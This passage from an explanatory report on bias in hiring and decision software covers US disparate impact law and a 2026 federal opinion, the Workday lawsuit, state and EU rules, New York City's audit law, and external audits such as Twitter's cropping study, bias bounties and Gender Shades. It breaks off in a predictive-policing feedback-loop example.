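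A team that tries several methods needs three separate sets of records for training, comparing the methods, and testing the one it chooses. If it compares the methods on the test data, it may choose one that did well there only by chance. After the final test, the team should report the number of people in each group who gained or lost a favorable decision, as well as the new gap.

Before testing, the team might have written down three conditions for release: a gap in true positive rates below 0.05, no fall of more than 0.02 in either group's rate, and accuracy of at least 80%. The invented screen meets these conditions if half of the applicants just below group B's old cutoff are qualified. If only a third are, accuracy falls to 78.5% and the screen fails. Hardt and colleagues advise adjusting outputs only when better data and input variables are no longer an option, so the team could try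 adding a work test that predicts performance well in group B.

If better data don't help either, the employer should abandon the screen. Recruiters will then decide, and they may be no fairer, as Amsterdam found when it returned to caseworkers. The employer can check by measuring the recruiters' selection rates and errors in the same way.

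## Checking compliance with discrimination law

Some bias corrections that work well in testing are illegal. A hiring screen with different cutoffs for men and women may identify qualified people equally well in both groups, but US law forbids employers from setting different cutoffs by sex or race on an employment test. A team should therefore check the law before choosing a correction, and ideally before choosing a target.

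### The steps of a legal check

The team starts by listing every decision that the software influences and every place where it will be used. A Texas company that fills jobs in California, New York City and Germany may have to follow the rules of all of them. The rules also differ in how much the software must influence a decision before they apply. New York City's hiring law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces a person's judgment, so the law may not cover an employer whose recruiters mostly ignore the tool's score.

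The next step is to work out who is liable. An employer normally answers for its own hiring decisions, including those made with purchased software. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), a Connecticut law that took effect on October 1, 2026 expressly bars employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims. Vendors may be liable too, which is the main issue in the lawsuit against Workday described below. The employer's contract with the vendor should say who tests the system and who supplies the data, because testing requires both the vendor's model and data on the employer's applicants.

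The team then lists what it must test, disclose and keep. These are the main duties for hiring software under five sets of rules:

| Rules | Testing | Disclosure | Records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US federal hiring law | No general duty, but the employer may have to justify a disparity | Nothing specific to software | Applications, for at least a year |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | An independent audit within the past year | Notice ten business days ahead, and a public summary of the audit | The summary stays online until six months after the last use |
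| California's employment regulations | No general duty, but testing counts in the employer's defense | Nothing specific to software | Applications and the software's data, for four years |
| California's privacy regulations | No general duty to test for bias | Notice before use, and an explanation on request | People's requests, for two years |
| EU AI Act | The vendor examines its data for bias | The deployer tells applicants | Vendor's documentation for ten years, deployer's logs for six months |

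An employer should keep more than the minimum records, including the scores, the cutoff and the software version. Without these, nobody can later determine whom the software rejected or why.

### How a disparate impact case works

US law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended it.

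The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job. In 1991, Congress added disparate impact to the text of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination. Title VII covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin.

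The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) describes the three steps of a case:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes the disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by identifying an alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

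Suppose an applicant sues over the invented hiring screen, which had an impact ratio of 0.70. The gap was far too large to be chance, but the applicant must also show that the screen caused it, rather than another part of the hiring process. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that white people held most of the better jobs. The Supreme Court ruled that the workers also had to identify a specific practice that caused the disparity.

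At the second step, the employer usually offers a validation study. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, describe three kinds. A criterion study shows that scores correlate with performance. A content study shows that the test samples the work itself, such as a typing test for a typist. A construct study shows that the test measures a trait the job requires.

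For a screen that only says yes or no, the correlation in a criterion study is

r = (n × B − S × Q) / √(S × (n − S) × Q × (n − Q)),

where n is the number of applicants, S the number selected, Q the number qualified, and B the number who were both. The invented screen has a correlation of 0.66 for group A and 0.57 for group B. It predicts qualification for both groups, though less well for group B, and an employer could use these figures in its defense.

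A real employer would find it harder to show that scores predict performance, because it knows only how the people it hired performed. Nearly all of them scored high, and a correlation across such a narrow range of scores tends to look too weak. Statisticians can adjust for this, and employers are expected to report the adjustment under the Guidelines. Biased labels are a more serious problem, because if a screen has learned managers' prejudice, its scores will match their ratings and it will appear valid.

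### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

An employer can search for alternatives before anyone sues. Models with nearly the same accuracy can have quite different impact ratios, so the team trains several and compares them. Here are some invented results:

| Version of the screen | Accuracy | Impact ratio | Extra cost per applicant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current | 81.2% | 0.70 | None |
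| Without unbroken years of employment | 81.0% | 0.78 | None |
| With a short work test | 83.0% | 0.88 | $15 |
| With half as many input variables | 76.5% | 0.91 | None |

The last version is probably too inaccurate to count as an alternative. The work test is better on both measures, but it would cost $15,000 for 1,000 applicants. Dropping unbroken employment costs nothing and causes only two more mistakes per 1,000 applicants, a difference so small that another sample might reverse it.

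The outcome of a lawsuit would depend on how strictly the court compared the versions. The Office of Legal Counsel thinks an alternative must be equally effective, taking cost into account, and that an applicant should lose if the alternative's effectiveness is reasonably debatable. Under that standard, an employer could refuse the work test because of its price and keep the employment variable because of a difference that the employer could not reliably measure. A less strict court might expect the employer to adopt the test, drop the variable, or do both. Whatever the standard, the team should record which versions it tried and why it rejected them.

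### When a correction becomes disparate treatment

An employer that corrects a disparity by taking account of people's race or sex may discriminate against those who lose out. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven, Connecticut, had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates did better than others and it feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court ruled that discarding them was illegal. Before taking race-based action, an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

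The law is clearest about cutoffs. The 1991 amendments to Title VII forbid employers to adjust scores or use different cutoffs on employment tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, so the group-specific cutoffs described in the previous section are a poor choice for hiring in the United States. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also forbids lenders to treat applicants differently by race or sex, so they could not simply adopt the race-specific credit cutoffs that Hardt and colleagues simulated.

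The other corrections use group membership less directly:

| Correction | Where it uses race or sex | Risk for a US employer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different cutoffs | In each decision | Forbidden for employment tests |
| Race or sex as an input to the model | In each decision | Probably disparate treatment |
| Reweighting or adversarial training | In training | Unsettled |
| Choosing between models by impact ratio | In testing | Unsettled, but probably lower |
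| A better target, better labels or more relevant inputs | Only to measure the result | Lowest |

Whether an employer may reweight its data before release is unsettled, and there are good arguments on both sides. *Ricci* permits an employer that is still designing a test to consider how to give people of every race a fair opportunity. Reweighting before release could count as this kind of design, since no applicant has yet earned a result that the employer would be taking away. But the Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. An employer that reweights its data to raise one group's selection rate would have trouble denying that purpose.

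The reason an employer records for changing a hiring model matters in a discrimination case. An employer can write "Managers underrated these employees, so we replaced the ratings" to document that it corrected an error. If it writes "We adjusted the model until the selection-rate ratio reached 0.8", it has described a racial target and given a rejected applicant useful evidence. A team that finds unreliable labels has a better model and a better legal position if it corrects them directly.

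Federal law treats age differently. It protects workers aged 40 and over but allows employers to favor older workers over younger ones. A more lenient cutoff for older applicants might therefore be legal under federal law, although some states also protect younger workers.

### The dispute over disparate impact

On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the rest of the US government, issued an opinion declaring the federal approach to disparate impact unconstitutional. Andrea Lucas, chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, had requested the opinion. The office condemned the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, but did not mention the rule by name.

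The opinion mainly argues that liability for unequal results pushes employers to choose people by race. It reasons that almost every job requirement disadvantages some group, so an employer's safest course is to balance its numbers by race. Because the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, the opinion concludes that the government cannot pressure employers to do so either. Its leading example is New Haven. The opinion also criticizes the burden of validation, since the Guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for a criterion study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study.

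The opinion would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect hidden intent to discriminate. Employers would only need to show that a practice was "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose, and courts would presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests relate to the job. Applicants would need strong proof that the practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative existed.

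Defenders of the older approach can point to *Griggs*. The Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, because it thought Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives. According to the opinion, however, intent was a serious possibility, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect.

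The opinion is harder to reconcile with the 1991 amendments. *Wards Cove* had made the employer's defense easier, but still required a practice to serve legitimate goals "in a significant way," so a merely convenient practice would seem to fail even that test. Congress rejected the decision's treatment of the defense and said that it wanted to restore the earlier standard. It also required alternatives to be judged under the law as of June 4, 1989, the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*, yet the opinion relies partly on that case for its "equally effective" test. The test also has some support from a 1988 opinion that four justices joined.

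Software sharpens the disagreement. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that EEOC commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democratic appointee, has warned that AI hiring tools can contain "inherent biases." A model trained on prejudiced ratings has no intent to discriminate, and its builders may have none either, so a rule against only intentional discrimination could miss the harm entirely. But the opinion's concern about balancing the numbers also applies to software. An employer that cared only about passing the four-fifths rule could release the version of the invented screen that passes by being less accurate for group B.

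According to the opinion, the requirement of equal treatment also means that White people and men can bring disparate impact claims on the same terms as anyone else. Some language models now favor Black or female names, so an employer that tests only for harm to minorities and women could overlook a legal risk.

### Where the four-fifths rule stands

The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that employers can still be liable under Title VII. Defendants are also likely to use the opinion's arguments in court. The change mostly affects who brings the cases. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* reports that the EEOC now faces a higher bar for suing on workers' behalf, which leaves more of these lawsuits to applicants and their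 lawyers.

The Guidelines were still in effect when the opinion appeared. On October 16, 2026, the EEOC and the Justice Department each sent the White House a proposal to rescind them. Both proposals were still under review about a week later, according to the government's *Executive Order Review Search Results*. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC had forecast final action in November and an effective date in January 2027. No final rule appears to have followed by early December.

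Federal policy on collecting the underlying data is inconsistent. On June 24, two weeks after the opinion, the White House office that reviews paperwork renewed the collection of applicant data under the Guidelines until June 2029, according to the employer association DirectEmployers (2026). In July, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the yearly reports in which larger companies count their workers by sex, race and type of job. The agency considers the reports a burden and thinks they may even encourage discrimination, according to *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026).

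Withdrawing the Guidelines would remove the four-fifths rule from federal employment guidance without changing Title VII. Courts were never bound by the rule and often look at statistical significance instead. An impact ratio below 0.8 would still be a sensible reason to investigate, but a ratio above 0.8 would offer even less protection than it does now. The withdrawal would not affect age or disability claims, which the Guidelines never covered.

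On June 29, the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, which had allowed some race-conscious responses to disparities. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied on those guidelines in good faith. An employer that adjusts its software by race now has less legal protection.

### Mobley v. Workday

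The most important private case concerns Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in February 2023, alleging that its AI recommendations discriminated by race, age and disability. Four other plaintiffs, all over 40, joined the case. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, they allege they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and were almost always rejected without an interview. Workday denies the allegations.

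The plaintiffs had applied for jobs with Workday's customers, not with Workday itself, so they first had to show that discrimination law could apply to the company. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated part of their applicant screening to it. If that theory succeeds at trial, other vendors could face similar claims and would find it harder to argue that bias is solely the customer's concern.

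In May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people must choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the requirement at this stage as a "low bar." The plaintiffs had to allege a shared policy, here the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants, but did not have to prove that it discriminated.

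Workday then argued that the federal age law does not let job applicants sue for disparate impact. HR Dive reports that Judge Lin rejected this argument in 2026 but dismissed some of the California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim. In July, Workday failed to get permission for an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The Justice Department's opinion does not help the company here because it expressly does not address age claims. However, employers have an easier defense under the age law, since they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

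On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's arguments and links to both filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened most of the people in the collective. It also says that each customer decides which features to turn on and whom to reject, so a court would have to examine the jobs one by one. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

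If the judge breaks up the collective, thousands of people will have to sue separately or give up. Few individuals could afford to have an expert analyze the software to challenge one rejection. But Workday's objection has some merit, because a model can disadvantage a group in one position and not in another, as Bommasani and colleagues found with pymetrics. A single figure for all of Workday's customers might therefore be misleading.

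Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless, because most job applications end in rejection or silence, and people who join such a lawsuit have probably been rejected often.

A better test would compare the gap between older and younger applicants at the two sets of employers. In this invented example, the feature makes a large difference to older applicants:

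| | Older applicants interviewed | Younger applicants interviewed | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employers without the feature | 10% | 12% | 0.83 |
| Employers with the feature | 6% | 12% | 0.50 |

An older applicant would mostly receive rejections both from employers with the feature and from those without it, so only the comparison by age reveals the problem. Even this comparison could mislead if the employers that chose the feature were already less willing to hire older people, so it would be best to follow the same employers before and after they turned it on.

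According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it. The expert also declined to give an opinion on what caused the disparities. The court has not yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates, and the case may end without an answer if nobody can connect applicants' ages with their scores.

### New rules in the states and the European Union

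States are adding their own duties while the federal government retreats. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected attribute. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, treat automated screening like any other hiring practice. If an applicant sues, the quality of the employer's bias testing and how the employer responded to the results can count for or against the employer.

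From January 1, 2027, California's privacy regulations add duties for larger businesses that use software to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in important decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. These businesses must notify people in advance, explain on request how the software reached its result, and in many cases let them opt out. An employer can refuse the opt-out if it uses the tool only to assess applicants' ability to do the job and the tool works as intended without unlawful discrimination. An employer that wants this exemption therefore has a good reason to test for bias.

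Colorado's SB 26-189 takes effect on the same day. It replaces a 2024 law that would have required deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess their systems' impact. The new law relies more on telling people that software influenced a decision and explaining unfavorable results. This is cheaper for companies, but an applicant who receives an explanation still can't tell whether the software rejects one group more often than another, because checking that requires the records of many applicants.

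The EU AI Act, by contrast, regulates the data directly. It classifies software for recruiting and evaluating applicants as high-risk, so vendors must use training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible. They must look for biases that could lead to discrimination, take steps to prevent and correct them, and identify gaps in the data. The data must also suit the place where deployers will use the system, so a vendor could not assume that records from Boston are suitable for a system used in Berlin.

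These duties resemble the data checks described earlier, but the Act does not set a maximum gap between groups, so a vendor could carry out every check and still sell a model with a disparity. Applicants would then have to rely on Europe's separate discrimination laws, which forbid neutral practices that put a group at a particular disadvantage unless those practices are appropriate and necessary to achieve a legitimate aim.

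Testing for bias requires data that European privacy law normally restricts, such as ethnicity, health and sexual orientation. The Act as passed in 2024 lets vendors of high-risk systems use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The vendor must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized records, would not be good enough. It must also limit access to the data, avoid sharing them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Sex and age are not on the restricted list, so a vendor can usually test for bias by sex or age under the ordinary privacy rules.

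Deployers may need the exception too, because only they know who applied. The European Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the Act would have extended it to them, so an employer should check whether the final amendments did so before collecting ethnicity data on this basis. The amendments moved the deadline for high-risk hiring systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. A vendor that starts now would have time to identify groups missing from its data and collect records from them.

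### Do compulsory audits work?

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use a covered hiring tool to commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two combined. Mills notes that employers can face fines of up to $1,500 a day for each violation.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices about their tools. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Less than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

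The compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool. If a fifth of them did, or about 78, then 23% of those required to publish had done so. If only the 18 that published did, then every covered employer complied. Wright and colleagues blame the law's design. Employers decide for themselves whether their software influences decisions enough to be covered, and those that decide it doesn't are not required to say so. An employer with a bad result also has a strong incentive to conclude that its tool is exempt.

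The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 review found that the city did little to resolve the uncertainty. The agency responsible had received only two complaints in two years. Misrouted calls may partly explain this, since three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line went to the wrong place. Applicants also can't complain about software they don't know exists. The agency examined 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

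Better enforcement would produce more audits, but the audits have weaknesses. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The law also does not require audits to cover age or disability. Auditors may pool records from several employers, which can hide a disparity in a particular job.

The method for tools that give scores creates another blind spot. The auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer interviews only those at the very top. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and their scores follow bell curves with the same spread but with averages a quarter of a standard deviation apart:

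| Applicants counted as selected | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top half, as in the audit | 550 | 450 | 0.82 |
| Top tenth, as in the employer's actual process | 122 | 78 | 0.64 |

The selection rates in the published audit would satisfy the four-fifths rule even though the actual rates for interviews did not. An employer can avoid this by giving the auditor the cutoff it actually uses and the results for each position, and publishing them alongside the required figures.

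Researchers do not yet know whether the law has made hiring fairer. Finding out would require selection rates from before and after employers commissioned their audits, ideally compared with rates at similar employers outside the city. The published summaries contain no such comparison, and the employers that chose to publish may have been those with the most favorable results.

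## User reports, appeals and repeat audits after release

Testing before release covers only the groups and uses that the team thought of. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes a team that spent months removing race and gender bias from image captioning software. After release, the team learned that the software labeled mosques and synagogues as churches.

### From a complaint to a cause

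In September 2020, a Twitter user posted a wide screenshot of a video call between two people. Twitter's software cropped it to a thumbnail that showed only the person with lighter skin. The user swapped the two people's positions and posted it again, but the thumbnail still showed the same person. Thousands of others then tried similar tests. One made a long picture with the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends, and the thumbnail showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Someone suggested that his red tie was the reason, but swapping the ties gave the same result. Twitter said it had tested the cropping for bias before using it.

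Shen and colleagues studied 15 cases in which users found a fault in an algorithm. They describe four phases: somebody notices a problem, others hear of it, users test explanations, and sometimes the company fixes it. An organization can set up the same process deliberately.

An employer first needs a way to receive reports. It could put a link in every rejection message and ask what happened, when, and what the applicant expected. It should also accept anonymous reports and reports from recruiters. Staff then sort the reports by how serious and how reversible the harm would be if the report were true, because sorting by the number of reports would put small groups last.

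Next, the team reruns the stored application through the version of the software that was in use at the time. If the fault reappears, the team changes one detail at a time to find out what matters:

| What the team finds | Where the fault probably lies |
| --- | --- |
| The stored record is wrong, for example because the form dropped a foreign degree | Data |
| The record is right, but the score changes with an irrelevant detail | Model |
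| The score is reasonable, but recruiters misread it or apply it to another job | Use |

One reproduced case does not establish a pattern. A Twitter user ran 92 trials with pairs of faces, which gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, too wide to detect a small preference. The company's own investigation, *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), used 10,000 trials for each pair of groups, with a margin of 1 point. In each trial, the researchers joined two random celebrity photographs, one from each group, and recorded which person the software chose. It favored white people over Black people, and more strongly favored women over men. It chose white women over Black men 63.5% of the time.

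To trace the cause, Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately. The preference for women remained, but the preference for white men over Black men reversed, so that preference must have depended on the rest of the picture. Most of the photographs had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out. In the user's 92 trials, the background was white and the software favored Black faces. Contrast with the background could explain both results, but Yee and colleagues consider this explanation speculative.

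They also found that the software magnified small differences in score because it always cropped around the highest-scoring point. If two faces scored 0.51 and 0.49, the first would appear in every thumbnail. Hiring software that forwards only the top-ranked applicant has the same problem.

Other users had complained that the software cropped pictures to show women's bodies instead of their heads. Yee and colleagues checked 100 photographs of each sex and found at most three crops per sex that missed the head, usually because of a jersey number or badge. This small check suggests that the software is unlikely to do this generally, but such a crop could still humiliate the woman pictured. Yee and colleagues recommended removing the automatic cropping, partly because better scores would not give users control over how their pictures looked.

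### Why complaints undercount harm

Twitter's users could see the fault and repeat the test for free, but a rejected job applicant sees only one decision and cannot tell how the employer treated similar people. In a rare exception, the technology entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson noticed that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score. But the comparison covered only one couple, and New York's financial regulator later reported finding no unlawful discrimination.

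How much attention a problem gets also depends on whether users can discuss it with each other. Shen and colleagues compare two rating sites. Business owners suspected that Yelp hid good reviews of companies that refused to buy advertising. They discussed it on Yelp's forum, and almost 700 unsuccessful lawsuits followed. Users of Booking.com discovered that the lowest score they could give a hotel was 2.5 out of 10, but they could not talk to each other on the site, and the problem got little publicity. Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum to 1.

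Counting complaints can hide a disparity. The invented hiring screen wrongly rejected 66 of group A's 330 qualified applicants (20%) and 63 of group B's 180 (35%). If a tenth of the wrongly rejected applicants complain, the employer hears from six or seven people in each group and may conclude that the screen treats the groups alike.

Dividing by the size of each group helps only if both groups are equally likely to complain. If wrongly rejected people in group B complain half as often as those in group A, perhaps because they expect nothing to come of it, 2% of A's qualified applicants will complain, compared with 1.75% of B's. An employer should therefore investigate complaints but never take a lack of them as evidence of fairness.

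### Appeals

In an appeal, a person asks the organization to change a particular decision. Some laws now require organizations to offer appeals or at least explain their decisions. The reviewer should judge the application without seeing the software's score and have the authority to reverse the result. The review also has to finish before the employer fills the job.

Appeals help only the people who make them, so the employer should also review a random sample of rejections that nobody appealed. The share of these that reviewers reverse can mislead, however. In the invented screen, 66 of the 300 people rejected from group A were qualified (22%), and so were 63 of the 260 rejected from group B (24%). The two shares are almost the same because group B has fewer qualified applicants overall. The employer has to convert them into true positive rates:

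true positive rate = qualified people selected / (qualified people selected + rejections × share that reviewers find qualified).

This gives 264 / (264 + 300 × 0.22) = 0.80 for group A and 117 / (117 + 260 × 0.24) = 0.65 for group B. With a sample of 100 rejections, the true rate for group B could be from about 0.58 to 0.74. The result also depends on the reviewers being fair.

### Bias bounties

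A bias bounty rewards outsiders for finding bias, much as software companies have long paid people who find security flaws. Twitter ran the first in 2021, giving entrants the cropping model, its code and one week to find harms that the company's own analysis had missed.

That analysis had concentrated on race and gender. The Next Web's *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021) reports that the winner, Bogdan Kulynych, generated realistic faces that varied in one feature or another and found that the model favored people who looked young, slim and light-skinned. Other entrants found that it sometimes cropped out people with gray hair or in wheelchairs, and that it favored Latin script over Arabic and emoji with lighter skin.

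Kulynych acknowledged that a week left too little time for rigor, but thought that early warnings were worth having even without proof. He also pointed out that many harms come from a system's design. For example, an algorithm that spreads clickbait to increase engagement may be working as its owner intended, so there is no bug to report.

*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) collects other criticisms of Twitter's contest. Twitter gave more points for harms that affected more people, which discouraged entrants from looking for harms to small groups such as transgender people. The prizes totaled $7,000 for five winners, and about 25 entrants got nothing. Twitter also chose a low-risk target, since users had already exposed the cropping algorithm and the company had partly retired it.

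Bias bounties remain rare. Kucenko and colleagues found only five programs up to late 2024, and Twitter was the only company that had run one on its own product. A company that offers a bounty has to check every claim, may attract bad publicity, and might have to withdraw the product. In a US Defense Department contest that required no coding, the winner found that a chatbot discriminated against pregnant women and tended to treat senior officers as men. But most winners across the programs had technical backgrounds, so bounties may not reach the people most affected by bias.

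A more formal design is *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*. An entrant submits a group for which the model works badly, along with a better model for that group. The organizer tests the new model on held-out records and, if it really is better, uses it for that group. The overall error then falls by

group's share of the population × reduction in the group's error.

If a group makes up 5% of applicants and its error falls from 0.30 to 0.20, the overall error falls by 0.005. Kucenko and colleagues report that 83 students took part in a bias bounty in 36 teams, and those who combined their own analysis with automated searches did better than those who relied on automation alone. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (2022) acknowledges that the method cannot find failures for people missing from the data. US employers would also need legal advice before using a separate model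 for a group defined by race or sex.

### The face-recognition audits

Outsiders can also test a product without an invitation. Joy Buolamwini became interested in face-analysis software when a program failed to recognize her face unless she wore a white mask. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial software that classifies faces as male or female on photographs of members of parliament, of whom 45% were women and 46% had darker skin. The software misclassified lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time, but misclassified darker-skinned women far more often.

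Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ in December 2017 and named them publicly two months later. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest error rates among four groups defined by sex and skin type.

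| Company | In the first audit? | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |

All three audited companies released new versions within seven months. Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, while those for lighter-skinned men hardly changed. The companies therefore narrowed the gap by improving the product for the people it had served worst, without making it worse for a better-served group, as some mitigation methods do.

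Public pressure probably contributed. The changes came quickly, they mostly helped the group that the audit had highlighted, and IBM and Microsoft mentioned the audit when they announced their new versions. But the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement the audit caused. That would require calculating

effect of the audit = change at audited companies − change at unaudited companies,

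and nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017. If Amazon's gap had been 49 points then, it would have shrunk by as much as IBM's without an audit. There were also only five companies, and the researchers did not choose at random which ones to audit. Some may already have been working on improvements.

A company's own figures can look much better than an outsider's. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on a copy of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only predictions with a confidence score of at least 99%. An employer should ask a vendor which cases its figures leave out.

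Companies may also fix only what auditors test. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested three companies' software on photographs of 80 celebrities. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both already faced public audits, had gaps between groups of 0.25 and 0.5 points in classifying gender. Clarifai, which had not been audited, had a gap of 19.1 points. But Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of about 29 points in estimating age. Age is harder to estimate, which leaves more room for a gap, and with only 20 celebrities in each group, a few unusual faces could affect the result. Raji and colleagues also question whether companies should improve gender classification at all, since it can harm transgender and non-binary people even when it works as intended.

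### Barcelona's employment agency

The face-recognition audits tested software in isolation. Galdón-Clavell's audit of Barcelona Activa, which revealed that candidates aged 55 and over were missing from the records, followed about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies through seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst chooses keywords and filters.
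4. The commercial platform searches for candidates.
5. The platform returns matching profiles.
6. The analyst picks a shortlist.
7. The employer decides whom to hire.

Women made up 51.5% of the candidates registered and 49.8% of those hired, a difference too small to be statistically significant. The shortlisting rates were less even:

| Jobs | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate / men's rate |
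| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did about as well as men in low-paid and part-time work but worse in higher-paid jobs. Candidates did not choose which vacancies the agency matched them with, so differences in where men and women applied cannot directly explain the gap. In 15 of 20 sectors, the agency also matched women to vacancies with lower average salaries than men.

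The audit could not determine whether the software, the analysts or the pool of candidates caused these gaps. The platform let analysts filter by sex and age, but the agency did not record which filters they used or whom the search excluded. The vendor also kept its ranking method secret. The records did not include skills or experience, so differences in qualifications may explain some of the gaps. The same person could also appear in many pairings, which makes the results less certain than if each pairing had involved different people.

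Over five years, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points to 1.3, partly because the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%. If women had the lower rate throughout and the two groups were about equal in size, the ratio of women's rate to men's rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87. Had it stayed at 0.69, the gap would still have shrunk to about 3.3 points, so the fall in the overall rate removed roughly half the original gap. The figure for 2017 is based on only four months of data.

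By these estimates, an audit in 2017 would have failed the four-fifths rule and one in 2022 would have passed, although the agency had documented no deliberate attempt to fix the problem. Such a change is called drift. Galdón-Clavell concludes that organizations should monitor continuously, with help from outside evaluators if they need it. Her firm, Eticas, sells audits, so it could benefit from this advice, but the change in Barcelona's figures is a good reason to measure more than once.

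### When decisions become data

Barcelona Activa did not systematically collect the outcomes of its shortlists. Organizations that do collect outcomes face another problem, a feedback loop in which the software's decisions affect the records used to train its next version. Such a loop can grow in predictive policing, for example, where software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols.

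Suppose two districts each have 100 crimes a month. The police have ten patrols, and each patrol records five crimes a month wherever it goes. By chance, the old records show 52 crimes in district A and 48 in district B. Every month, the software sends seven patrols to the district with more recorded crime and three to the other.

| Months of use | Total recorded in A | Total recorded in B | A's share |
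| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 52 | 48 | 52% |
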